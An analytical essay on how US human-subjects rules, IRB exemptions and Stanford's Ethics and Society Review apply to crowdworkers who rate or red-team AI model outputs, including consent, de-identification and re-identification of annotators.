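A researcher who downloads a file of ratings has no contact with the workers, so the workers can be human subjects only if the file contains identifiable private information. If the researcher cannot readily identify them, the study has no human subjects and needs no exemption, consent or IRB. The 2017 Federal Register notice applies this reasoning to registries of patient data. A study that only obtains and analyses non-identified information from a registry is outside the rule, and the same should hold for a preference dataset.

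The answer can differ for the lab that collected the ratings. Under the HHS guidance of January 2018 described earlier, the rule still covers that lab's own analysis of the workers after the identifiers are removed. Two labs could therefore run the same analysis on the same file, and only the lab that collected the ratings would need a review or an exemption.

Some advice to researchers is stricter than the rule. Maloy and Bass (2020), in *Understanding Broad Consent*, recommend that investigators studying de-identified tissue samples ask the IRB to waive consent. This is unnecessary because, in its 2017 notice, HHS dropped its proposal to bring non-identified samples under the rule. Applying the same advice to anonymous ratings would do no harm, but the rule doesn't require researchers to request a waiver for them.

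### Reusing identifiable data under category 4

If the identifiers remain, the researcher can look to exempt category 4. It covers secondary research, which means reusing identifiable information that someone first collected for another purpose or study. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.104. Exempt research* reproduces the Common Rule's wording. The project must meet at least one of four conditions:

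- the information is publicly available;
- the investigator records it in such a way that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are, does not contact them and will not re-identify them;
- it is health information, and the federal health-privacy rules known as HIPAA already regulate the investigator's use of it;
- the research is by or for a federal agency, using information that the government collected for non-research purposes and protects under certain privacy laws.

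None of these requires consent or limited IRB review. Most reuse of labels would have to rely on public availability or on recording the data without identifiers.

According to the Federal Register notice, "publicly available" information includes information that a company gives to any member of the public who asks, even if they must register or pay a fee. A file of ratings with the workers' names on an open data-sharing site would probably qualify, whether or not the workers had agreed to its publication. The officials reasoned that IRB review would not reduce the risk of studying information that is already public.

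That reasoning does not account for what a researcher might add to the information. The ban on re-identifying people appears only in the condition about recording. One commenter asked HHS to extend it to public datasets, but HHS did not do so in the final text. So a researcher who uses a private file under category 4 must not re-identify the workers, but one who uses a public file containing partial identifiers has no such explicit duty. An IRB could answer that a name the researcher works out is new information that was never public. This is the better reading, though the text does not settle the question.

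Before 2018, the equivalent exemption covered only data that existed when the study began. Category 4 also covers data collected later, so a researcher could plan a study today of ratings that a vendor will gather next spring. But the vendor must be collecting them for an unrelated purpose. If the researcher and the vendor design the ratings together for the study, they are collecting data for it directly, which category 4 does not cover.

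### The consent statement on future use

When a study needs informed consent and collects identifiable information, 45 CFR 46.116(b)(9) requires the consent form to include one of two statements. The lab can warn people that it might remove the identifiers and then use the data for future research or pass it to other investigators without asking again. Otherwise, it must promise not to use or share the data for future research, even without identifiers. The regulation does not require the lab to describe the future research.

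Both statements cover only future research studies, which leaves out much of what happens to preference data. A company that uses old labels to improve its chatbot may not be doing research as the rule defines it. A lab could promise "no future research" and then sell the labels to that company without technically breaking its promise. Few workers would understand the promise that way. An IRB can prevent this by asking the lab to mention product training in the consent form, on the grounds that a reasonable person would want to know about it.

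The requirement also does not apply to exempt surveys, a category that includes much preference labelling. A worker in an exempt study may therefore be told nothing about future use of their data.

### What broad consent requires

Broad consent is a separate option for storing identifiable information and using it in later studies. Exempt category 7 covers the storage and category 8 covers the later research, but neither covers the original collection. A lab that wants to keep identifiable ratings for future studies would therefore ask for broad consent in addition to whatever the original study requires.

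The form needs many of the usual items, such as the risks, the benefits and the right to refuse. Maloy and Bass list several more that are particular to broad consent:

- the types of research that investigators may conduct;
- what information they may use, whether the lab may share it, and with what types of institution;
- how long the lab may keep and use it, which can be indefinitely;
- if the lab won't tell people about specific studies, a statement to that effect, with a warning that they might have refused some of them;
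- whom to contact about their rights or about harm from the research.

An IRB cannot leave out or alter any of the required items. If someone refuses broad consent, the IRB cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable information. A lab therefore has to record who refused. As the rule is worded, however, the refusal covers only identifiable information, so the lab could remove the identifiers and use the ratings unless it had promised not to.

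Categories 7 and 8 both need limited IRB review. For category 7, the IRB checks the consent and how the lab documents it. It must also check privacy if the lab changes its data storage for research purposes, such as by putting the data in a repository for other investigators or keeping it longer than planned. For category 8, the IRB checks privacy and decides whether the new study is within the scope of the consent. The lab cannot plan to give people their individual results, so it could not use category 8 if it planned to show raters a profile of their own preferences.

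Broad consent seems to be uncommon, although nobody appears to have counted. Walch-Patterson reported anecdotal evidence in 2020 that many institutions found it too burdensome, because they would have to pay for tracking software and train staff to use it. She doubted that categories 7 and 8 would ever be feasible. *Broad-scale informed consent*, a survey of 61 centres in a federal medical research network, is more encouraging. It found that 37 were working on at least one of three areas: contacting participants again, using biospecimens and sharing clinical data. But the survey deliberately used a looser definition than the Common Rule's, so it is weak evidence about categories 7 and 8, and it did not cover labelling. AI labs have little reason to choose broad consent when they can remove identifiers and avoid the rule.

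### Is "training AI models" specific enough?

A broad consent form must describe the future research well enough for a reasonable person to decide whether to allow it. Maloy and Bass think broad categories are enough, since nobody can list every possible study. They advise naming research that raises sensitive ethical, moral, religious or cultural issues, such as work with embryonic stem cells.

By that standard, "training AI models" is probably too vague because it leaves out what the model is for. The phrase covers a spelling checker, a chatbot that refuses to help with crimes and a system that guesses people's religion from what they write. Many people would accept the first but object to the last. More than half of the US data workers in the union survey described earlier were concerned about surveillance, so the difference is likely to matter to them.

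A vague description also weakens the IRB's later check. If the form allows any AI training, nearly every proposal is within its scope, so the IRB has almost nothing to decide. A better form might allow "training and testing chatbots, including commercial ones, and studying how people's backgrounds affect their judgments". If the lab also expects to predict individuals' opinions, it should say so in a separate sentence. The lab could also exclude police or military use, but only if it can control who gets the data.

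### Projects without definite plans

The Common Rule already lets an agency fund work that may involve human subjects before anyone knows exactly how (45 CFR 46.118). Examples include training grants and projects that must finish an instrument before testing it on people. Unless the research is exempt or the agency has waived the rule, researchers may not involve human subjects until an IRB has approved the specific project.

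Section 46.118 is only a partial precedent for open-ended datasets. It allows a project to be funded before its plans for involving human subjects are settled, but those plans must still be made and reviewed before anyone takes part. With a preference dataset, the new research question often comes after the workers have finished, when an IRB can no longer warn them about the content or improve their pay.

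Section 46.119 comes closer, because it covers research that began without any intention of involving human subjects. If the investigators later propose to involve them, an IRB must first review the change, with the same exceptions. A lab that collected labels purely to compare replies, and then decided to study the workers, could reasonably go back to its IRB under this section. But the section does not cover an outside team using non-identified data, because that team never involves human subjects in the legal sense.

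### Splitting a study in two

Kaushik and colleagues describe two ways researchers could avoid review without changing what happens to the workers. In one, a team collects data that includes information about the workers, analyses only the other data, and releases the full dataset without identifiers. A second team then analyses the information about the workers. Because the first team did not analyse that information and the second never interacted with the workers, both may conclude that they have no human subjects.

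In the two-protocol version, one team first submits a protocol to collect all the data but analyse only the information that is not about the workers. The same team then removes the identifiers and submits a second protocol to study the workers.

If the same research were a single study, an IRB could review both how the team treated the workers and how it used their data. Removing identifiers protects workers from disclosure but not from bad conditions during the work. Medical records are different because professional rules already govern how doctors treat patients. When researchers reuse data from an ordinary medical study, an IRB has usually reviewed the original study. For a machine-learning dataset, an IRB may have reviewed neither the collection nor the reuse.

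The collect-and-release gap may be narrower than it looks, because the definition of a human subject also includes people whose information an investigator only "uses". Publishing workers' ages and ratings for other scientists to study is arguably a research use. OHRP could adopt this reading in guidance without amending the rule, and an IRB could adopt it now.

The two-protocol gap is probably even narrower, because HHS's 2018 guidance already applies to a team that collected the data itself. The IRB may, however, see only the second protocol, on a form where researchers state whether the data are anonymous but not who collected them. Adding a question about who collected the data would catch most cases.

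Splitting a study does not always avoid a serious review, since many of the combined studies would have been exempt surveys that an administrator might have checked in a few minutes. The missed review matters most when the work was unpleasant, as in the study by Xu and colleagues that had workers provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

### Recognising workers from what they wrote

Kaushik and colleagues' main example of the collect-and-release gap is a study of three datasets written by crowdworkers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) suspected that models were learning the habits of a few prolific workers instead of the task. They trained BERT, a language model, on each dataset with and without a code showing who wrote each example. They also trained it to recognise the writers from the text alone.

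| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Workers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Accuracy without worker codes | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with worker codes | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Score for recognising busy workers | Below 0.5 | 0.8 for the busiest | 0.76 to 0.91 |

In the recognition test, the model assigned each text to one of the five most productive workers or to a sixth group for everyone else. It was scored by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a worker's texts that the model found with how often it was right when it named that worker. The busiest OpenBookQA worker had written 24% of that dataset, so the model had plenty of text to learn from.

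Models were more accurate on all three datasets when given the identity of the worker who wrote each example, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. When Geva and colleagues tested OpenBookQA models on questions by workers whose work was not in the training data, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split. They recommended using different workers for training and testing, which researchers can do only if the dataset has worker codes.

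The study matched texts to codes, not names, and only for people whose writing had already been given to the model. It worked best for those who had written the most. The same method could still link a worker's texts across two datasets that use different codes, or to posts the worker had signed elsewhere.

Kaushik and colleagues say the creators of all three datasets released them with anonymised worker codes. But Geva and colleagues thank the researchers Sam Bowman and Alon Talmor for providing the annotation information for MNLI and CommonsenseQA, so the codes for those two datasets seem to have been shared privately. Private sharing would leave the same gap in oversight, but outsiders would find it harder to notice.

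### Newer evidence on identifying raters

A choice between two replies reveals less than a sentence does, but many choices together can be distinctive. Suppose Project B's 1,500 people all judged the same 20 pairs, each pair split opinion evenly, and the answers were independent. With 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns, the chance that anyone else shared a particular person's pattern would be about 0.14%. Actual patterns are less distinctive because opinions cluster and people change their minds. To identify someone this way, an outsider would also need to know how that person had answered.

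Background details can also identify a person, much as a code does. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tests whether language models predict a person's judgments better when given the person's age, gender, race and education. The gains were largest for people whose combination of details was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent or substantial gain for people with common combinations. The researchers concluded that the models were using unusual combinations to recognise individuals rather than learning how demographic groups judge texts. This is a good reason for Project B to publish these details as broad groups.

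Researchers can now also imitate individual raters. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes models that learn how particular annotators explain their labels. The researchers warn that repeated behaviour may reflect sensitive personal patterns, and that such models require appropriate consent. They considered testing whether people who know an annotator could recognise that person in the model's output, but left this for later work because of the privacy risk.

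*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reuses PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people described earlier, and another dataset called PluriHarms to study how often raters are inconsistent. The researchers could not usefully predict inconsistency from raters' demographics or their psychological and behavioural traits. They concluded that it depends on how a rater interacts with a topic and is not a stable trait of the rater. The study illustrates reuse for a new purpose, because a dataset about differences between people became evidence about whether individuals have settled preferences.

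Removing worker codes makes it harder for outside teams to look for patterns in rating behaviour, but does not always prevent it. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, has no worker codes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses the position of each rating in the file as a substitute and finds clear differences in scores between positions. The researchers were not trying to identify anyone, and a position may not correspond to one person.

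### What became of Anthropic's preference data

In 2022 Anthropic released a large set of judgments about which model replies were more helpful or more harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how crowdworkers made it. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to draw out harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, working without a definition of harm. By 2024, other papers had cited the work more than 1,000 times, and developers had used the data to train more than 200 models.

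Some of these uses were close to the original purpose. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, uses the 42,000 comparisons about harmlessness to train a reward model with a method that needs less computation. A worker who knew that the choices would train AI could have expected this kind of use, though perhaps not by a different organisation.

Other uses went beyond what Anthropic recommended. In its notes with the dataset, Anthropic explains that the preferences are for training reward models and advises against training chatbots directly on the conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues first trained three older models on the preferred replies, as earlier researchers had done. This was a reasonable way to study the data, but it shows that a developer cannot control how others use a dataset after release just by giving advice.

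In the same study, the researchers also used the dataset to assess the workers' judgment. They read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, in that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative. To see how workers had interpreted "harmful", the researchers also sorted their prompts by topic, and found that the topics ranged from alphabet soup to bestiality and violent crime.

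Under the University of Washington's broad test, at least, how people interpret an instruction is information about them. The study very probably had no human subjects in the legal sense, because the preference file does not identify the workers. Still, workers who wrote shocking prompts because the job required it could hardly have expected researchers to later read those prompts as evidence of what crowdworkers consider harmful.

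Anthropic released a related file that carries a greater risk. It contains the crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harmful replies. According to Anthropic's notes on the data, each attempt is labeled with an arbitrary code for the worker and the worker's platform, Upwork or Mechanical Turk. The code links all of a person's attempts, which average about 120. A researcher could therefore try the 2019 recognition test on this file, and a successful match to someone's signed writing would connect that person to a long list of offensive prompts.

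### When "not applicable" is the right answer

Researchers who reuse ratings can truthfully report that questions about human subjects do not apply to them. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) used existing human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, not Anthropic's data, to predict how much people would value the improvement from optimising a model against an imperfect score.

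Choi and colleagues answered "N/A" to the NeurIPS checklist's items on crowdwork and IRB approval because they analysed existing annotations and had no new contact with people. This follows the checklist's instructions. But if every later user gives the same answer, only the original collectors have to account for how they treated the raters, and nobody has to if those collectors were a company that never wrote a paper.

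The checklist could fill this gap with little extra work. It already includes an item for the licence of each dataset used, which Choi and colleagues completed, marking some licences as "not specified". Authors could report the review status of the original collection in the same place. "Not stated" would be an acceptable answer, and if it appeared often enough for a dataset, the creators might publish the missing information.

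### Adding "releases" to the definition

Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the collect-and-release gap by changing the definition of a human subject. A person would count as one when an investigator obtains information about them through interaction and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. A lab planning to release data that others could use to study the workers would need IRB approval before collecting it, even if the released file was anonymous. The rule would still not cover later users unless they tried to re-identify people.

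The proposal schedules the review at the right time, while the IRB can still affect how the lab treats its workers. It has less effect when a lab decides to publish only after the work is finished. The release would then bring the work under the definition, but the IRB could do little beyond asking the lab to remove details or keep the file private.

It would also be hard to tell which datasets the change covered. The word "releases" would leave the "about whom" test in place, so IRBs that disagree about whether a preference is information about the worker would still disagree. If the test were instead whether someone could use the data to study the workers, it would cover almost every dataset with worker codes, and the HelpSteer2 example suggests it might cover some without them.

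The most serious drawback is that the new duty might discourage labs from sharing data openly. A lab facing a slow IRB could avoid the duty by removing the worker codes or not releasing the dataset. Without the codes, other researchers could not check whether a few people had produced most of the data. Keeping the dataset private would be worse for science and no better for the workers, who would have done the same tasks. Companies without federal support could still publish whatever they liked.

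The size of this effect would depend on the form of review. The 703 crowdsourcing papers that Shmueli and colleagues found amount to about 117 a year. If each needed an exemption request that took four hours to prepare, research teams would together spend about 468 hours a year on them. That is a small burden, but a two-month delay for each dataset would be a much larger one, particularly for students. The amendment would therefore work best with a same-day checklist for harmless tasks and a fuller review for disturbing content or detailed personal data.

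HHS has been reluctant to regulate data sharing. In 2015 it proposed to limit the purposes for which investigators could share identifiable research information. Few commenters discussed the limits, and most of those who did had concerns. HHS dropped the limits in its 2017 Federal Register notice, along with the rest of the proposed privacy standards. A new duty that also covered anonymous data would probably meet more resistance. Some commenters preferred stronger penalties for re-identifying people without permission. Such penalties would protect workers' privacy without discouraging publication, but they would not improve how labs treat workers during the work.

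### Reviewing linked studies together

Adding "releases" would not address the case of a team that keeps its data and splits the work into two protocols. For that case, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that IRBs review a portfolio, a group of studies with common objectives. The idea comes from drug development, where several trials may inform one decision about a drug. An IRB would ask whether any study in the group would produce or analyse information about the workers.

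Researchers would have to describe their future questions in advance, but they often don't know them. A cautious team might list every question it could imagine, so that a simple labelling task would formally count as human-subjects research, while a less careful team might list only the first study. Kaushik and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that researchers consult the IRB about which later questions would change the project's status.

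A narrower version would be easier to run. The lab could list the information it will keep about each worker, such as codes, timing, age or politics, and agree to return to the IRB before analysing any of it. The IRB would only need to know what research the data could support, which the lab usually knows before it hires anyone, and would not have to predict the research itself. The agreement would not bind an outside team, so it would complement but could not replace the "releases" amendment.

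### Later uses of Projects A and B

The table assumes that universities and the lab apply the Common Rule to all their research. It also assumes that Project A's lab replaced the worker IDs with random codes and kept no key, except in the row about matching IDs.

| Later use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Project A's lab trains another reward model on the labels | Same as the original project |
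| Project A's lab studies why particular workers disagree | Human-subjects research, possibly exempt under category 2 |
| Another university studies the same question with the coded file | No human subjects |
| Another university matches Project A's original worker IDs to names | Human-subjects research that fails category 4's recording condition |
| Another university compares religious groups using Project B's published file | No human subjects, if the groups are broad |
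| A company trains a commercial chatbot on Project B's file | Outside the Common Rule |
| A university uses a model trained on Project B's file to guess the religion of identifiable people from their private chats | Human-subjects research on those people, but not on the original raters |

Project A's lab might give its file to a colleague at another university so that the colleague can study the workers without a review. This is legitimate if the colleague thought of the study independently. If the lab and the colleague planned the study together before the lab collected the labels, the collection was part of the colleague's research, and the project needs a review or an exemption. The lab should record when the idea for the study arose, for the same reason it should keep a dated plan of the original project.

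The people whose religion the model guesses become human subjects, although they never took part in Project B. The model's users need a review or an exemption because they are generating identifiable private information about these people. The original raters have no say under the rule, even though their answers made the predictions possible. The notice for Project B included a warning that anyone might use the file to train AI, but it did not mention this kind of use. Adding "including models that predict people's beliefs" would make the warning more honest and might lead some people to decline.

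Project B's lab might also keep a second, more detailed file that could identify people, and share it only with approved researchers. An outside university could use that file under category 4 if it recorded the information without identifiers and did not contact or try to re-identify anyone. The file would probably not count as publicly available, because the lab would choose who could see it.

If outside researchers needed the identifying details, one option would be broad consent, which the lab would have to request during the original study, while it could still reach everyone. If 150 of the 1,500 people refused, the lab could share identifiable records for only the other 1,350. If most of the refusals came from one religious minority, later studies of those records would underrepresent the people with the most reason to worry about being identified.

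## Who weighs the effects of the trained system?

A model that guesses people's religion from their private chats could hurt many people who never rated a reply. An IRB reviewing Project B would normally leave out that harm because, under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), boards assessing risk should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy. In a labelling project, the trained model may affect far more people than the rating task does, so this exclusion can leave most of the consequences unreviewed.

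### Where the exclusion came from

The National Commission proposed excluding long-range effects from board review in its 1978 report on IRBs, which the Federal Register published that November. When HHS included the exclusion in draft regulations, a few commenters found it unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others supported it. HHS kept it in the 1981 final rule, explaining that boards should weigh only what could follow from carrying out the study itself and ignore any later influence on public policy.

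The same Commission took a wider view in the Belmont Report, which recognises that research can bring risks and benefits to society and to particular groups within it. The report gives special weight to the people in the study, but does not tell reviewers to ignore everyone else. An IRB that follows the regulation will consider fewer of these wider effects than the Belmont principles call for.

### Reasons to keep social effects away from IRBs

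HHS gave little argument for the exclusion in 1981, but another dispute over the same draft rule suggests one. The draft would have required IRBs to judge whether a study's scientific methods were appropriate. Many commenters objected that the boards lacked the expertise, and some feared for academic freedom. HHS withdrew the requirement and left scientific methods to peer review. Predicting how a chatbot will affect the labour market is harder than judging a study's methods, and a board of five may have no member who has studied the question.

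A board that could weigh social effects could also block findings it disliked. For example, a university might want workers to compare a chatbot's legal advice with advice from human lawyers. If the chatbot does better, law firms may cut jobs. An IRB that counted those losses as a risk could stop the study before anyone knew the result. Lawyers' jobs would be no safer, and lawyers would know much less about how the chatbot's advice compares with theirs.

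Weighing the trained system's effects also takes the IRB's attention away from the people in the study, who rely on it to look after their interests. A board that spends an hour of its meeting on the future of work has less time to ask whether raters can stop without losing pay.

These are good reasons not to give the job to an IRB. They don't show that nobody should do it.

### When the labels become part of the product

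The exclusion is easiest to defend when many people make decisions between a study and its effects. For example, legislators may argue for years about a sociologist's finding on welfare before they act on it, if they act at all. With human feedback, a company can train a model on this month's labels and release it next month, so the effects are hard to call "long-range".

It is also doubtful that the company is applying "knowledge". It may collect 20,000 comparisons and learn nothing that anyone could write down. It uses the labels as material for building the product, and the workers' judgments influence every reply the chatbot gives.

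An IRB could rely on these points to read the exclusion narrowly, but HHS's 1981 explanation conflicts with that reading. Selling a chatbot is not part of conducting the research that produced the labels. A trial in which the lab studies how pupils use the chatbot would be part of conducting research, and those pupils would themselves be human subjects. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, people generally take the rule to mean that IRBs should decline to review risks to society.

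Deleting the exclusion would not by itself require an IRB to weigh harm to the chatbot's users, because the approval criteria in section 46.111 concern risks "to subjects". HHS would have to rewrite those criteria to cover harm to the public. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* notes that the Common Rule requires reports of unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others" but has few other provisions about people outside a study.

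Another route is to widen the definition of a human subject. Microsoft's research ethics programme, which began in 2013, considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, call this approach unfortunately rare. A company can adopt it for its own research without waiting for HHS. If a federal regulation made the same change, everyone a chatbot might affect could become a human subject, and no lab could seek consent from all of them.

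### Harm to workers, groups and the public

The exclusion affects some harms much more than others.

| Harm | Who bears it | Can an IRB count it as a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Nightmares from violent text | The worker | Yes |
| Loss of work to the trained model | The worker | Probably not |
| Distress at having helped a project the worker objects to | The worker | Arguably yes |
| A published finding that stigmatises a religious group | Members of the group, including some workers | Disputed |
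| A chatbot that serves a minority badly | Members of the group, including some workers | No |
| Help for criminals, or jobs lost across the economy | The public | No |

The exclusion matters most for loss of work, because a worker who is a human subject would otherwise have a claim to the IRB's attention. Labellers face this risk. In 2022 Anthropic described a training method in which a model, rather than a person, chose the less harmful of two replies. But even without the exclusion, an IRB might give displacement little weight in a single study. A worker on Project A supplies 0.5% of the labels. By refusing the job, that worker would lose the pay and hardly delay the model. The harm comes from the combined work of thousands of workers, so collective bargaining can address it better than a review of one study.

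Distress at having contributed to a product is different, because the work can cause it even if the product never harms anyone. A pacifist might be deeply upset to learn that their ratings had trained a military system. An IRB could treat this as a foreseeable psychological risk of taking part. It could also address it through consent, because the exclusion limits only how the IRB assesses risks. The board can require the lab to tell workers that they would be training a military chatbot without judging whether the chatbot is good for the world.

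A reward model can harm a group simply by pooling all raters' choices. Suppose 90% of raters belong to a majority group and choose reply A 80% of the time, while the other 10% belong to a minority and choose A only 10% of the time. Overall, 73% of the choices are for A (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1). The reward model therefore gives A the higher score, and training makes replies like A more common for everyone, including the minority who usually rejected it.

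An IRB can look at part of this problem, because it must check that the selection of subjects is equitable. In 1981 HHS applied that test to studies that draw too heavily on minorities or poor people, and expected researchers to justify doing so. A chatbot is more likely to serve a group badly when the lab recruits too few people from that group. The board can ask about recruiting too few people as well, but it can't weigh how the finished chatbot treats the group.

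Published findings can also hurt a group even when nobody in it is named. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. In 2010 Arizona State University's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members. Project B could cause similar harm on a smaller scale if it reported that one religious group was the most willing to accept false medical advice. The finding would affect the reputation of every member, including those who had refused to take part.

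An IRB could treat publication as part of the research and consider the distress it would cause the raters, or treat it as an application of knowledge gained from the research and ignore that distress. The first reading seems better when the lab plans the publication from the start. Even then, the board would protect only the raters, not the rest of their group.

### How Stanford reviews social risks

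Stanford set up a separate body for these questions in 2020, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release grant money until researchers have completed the review. They can still do the project with other funding, but the condition reaches people who would never volunteer to discuss ethics.

Applicants send their proposal with a short statement on the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added a second part that requires them to give a principle for reducing the risk and show how their design follows it.

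The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund and sends only those to the ESR. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one. The panel draws on fields from computer science and medicine to philosophy and sociology. Each reader comments on the proposal and rates their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It can ask the researchers to respond, several times if necessary, before making a recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

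One of the first large proposals concerned AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to justify replacing teachers. The researchers cited work that ranked teaching among the jobs AI was least likely to displace. They also promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher. The panel accepted the answer. The promise is a better safeguard than the forecast, which could quickly go out of date, but it binds only that team, and a company that copied the tutor could leave out the teacher.

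### What the first-year evaluation found

In its first year, the ESR reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller seed grants. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so both figures are imprecise, and Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the second. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change. One was considering making privacy the focus of a project on sensors in buildings.

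The evaluation had no comparison group and no measure of what researchers thought beforehand. Some researchers had applied partly because of the ESR, so they may have been unusually receptive. The evaluation measured opinions and plans, so it could not show that the review had prevented any harm. The perfect approval record could mean that the panel improved weak proposals or that it had lenient standards. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects.

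The researchers' complaints were mostly about guidance. One, in medicine, wanted help deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks, and did not get it. Another questioned how much authority the panel should have when, unlike an IRB, it would face no consequences for approving a harmful project. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the panel lacked people from affected communities. They respond to worries about academic freedom by pointing out that researchers can find money elsewhere, but concede that the issue would need more thought if the practice spread. If every major funder required such a review, an unfavourable decision could end a project.

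### The people the ESR leaves out

The Ethics and Society Review's template asks applicants to leave out anything an IRB should handle, including "fair wages for participants in your studies". It does cover the research's later effects on wages and jobs outside the lab. A lab would therefore have to consider whether its chatbot might eventually put labellers out of work, but not how much it pays them during the study.

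This division makes sense only if an IRB is protecting the workers. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Stanford's IRB does not regard research about an algorithm as human-subjects research. A project like A could go to both offices and neither would examine how the lab treated its raters. The IRB would decide that the raters weren't human subjects, and the ESR would regard their pay and working conditions as the IRB's responsibility.

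In the first year, applicants raised matters that belonged with an IRB, such as consent or data security, in 14 of the 35 seed statements, and panellists raised them on six projects. Bernstein and colleagues hoped that better training would reduce this overlap. Less overlap would save time for most research, but for labelling it would remove one of the few chances for someone outside the lab to ask about the workers. It would help to make a simple exception that lets the ESR accept questions about anyone whose work the project depends on, unless an IRB has agreed to review their treatment.

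### What has become of it since

The ESR has continued, and Stanford HAI (2024) reported that it had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Bias was the most common risk, in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). The letter lists four other common risks, and the treatment of data workers is not among them.

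Concerns about misuse have led to some of the ESR's most substantial work. One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, which someone could also use to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the ESR for more help. The ESR then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

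Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required a one-page ESR statement with each proposal, due that August. It offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and listed the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria.

A much larger funder, the National Science Foundation, may follow. When NSF asked for advice on the change, it explained that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act directs it to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when reviewing proposals. Stanford HAI suggested that applicants, who already describe how their work could benefit society, should also describe how it could do harm. It thought that adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than creating a separate process. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, preferred a separate process. Its *Washington Update* says that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of a scientific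 field may not be able to judge social risks. The disagreement is much like the one over IRBs in 1981, and the case for specialist reviewers is still strong.

### Conference reviews and release decisions

Conferences ask about social effects later than funders do. NeurIPS introduced a broader impact statement in 2020 and later moved the question into its checklist, where authors report whether they have discussed possible harms to society. Reviewers can refer a troubling paper to ethics specialists. Bernstein and colleagues point out that such requirements take effect only at the end of a project. By then the raters have finished, and the model may already be in use.

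The same NeurIPS checklist covers the pay of the workers who supplied the labels and the risks they faced, but it treats the workers and the social effects as separate subjects. No item covers whether the system might replace the people who helped to train it, or whether they knew what it was for.

AI companies' release assessments come closest to reviewing the finished product. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, focuses on whether a model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or speed up its own improvement. Companies sometimes consider broader effects. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, discussed the model's likely effect on jobs, including legal work. These assessments do not require a company to find out what happened to its labellers.

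Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, includes a short passage on crowdworkers. In it, the company commits to using only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow safe workplace practices. The passage describes a purchasing policy but gives no pay rates, hours or injury figures. A release assessment also comes too late to change the work, and the company that wants to sell the model usually decides whether to release it.

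Any review before release has to rely on predictions. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that prior approval is not enough, partly because some researchers treat it as a formality, and propose adding a review afterwards. This would suit trained models well, because a panel could compare the developer's predictions with what users had experienced six months after release. The panel could not undo the harm, but it could change the next round of labelling.

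### Project C under each kind of review

Project C would fall outside the ESR because no university grant pays for it. At $15 an hour, its 117,000 hours would cost about $1.76 million in wages, nearly as much as Stanford's 2026 round of seed grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar condition to something else researchers need, such as permission to hire. For Project C, the obvious choice is the labelling budget, which the client could withhold from the vendor until a panel had reviewed the plan.

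A panel that followed Stanford's template could consider the risk of someone leaking the contractors' prompts, which would amount to a manual for attacking chatbots. It could also consider that a model trained to avoid violent and sexual text might turn away a rape survivor looking for help, a serious harm to a group the client presumably wants to protect. But the template would exclude the contractors' 390 hours of exposure as a matter for an IRB, and Project C has no IRB.

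The panel should consider the contractors and the public together because their interests can conflict. Halving the hours of testing would spare the contractors much distress but might leave the chatbot easier to misuse. An IRB could weigh the contractors' distress against the knowledge gained, but would leave out any harm the chatbot did to the public. The ESR would consider the public but not the contractors' distress. At present the client, which gains from the product and doesn't do the testing, decides how much harm to 300 people is acceptable for a safer product.

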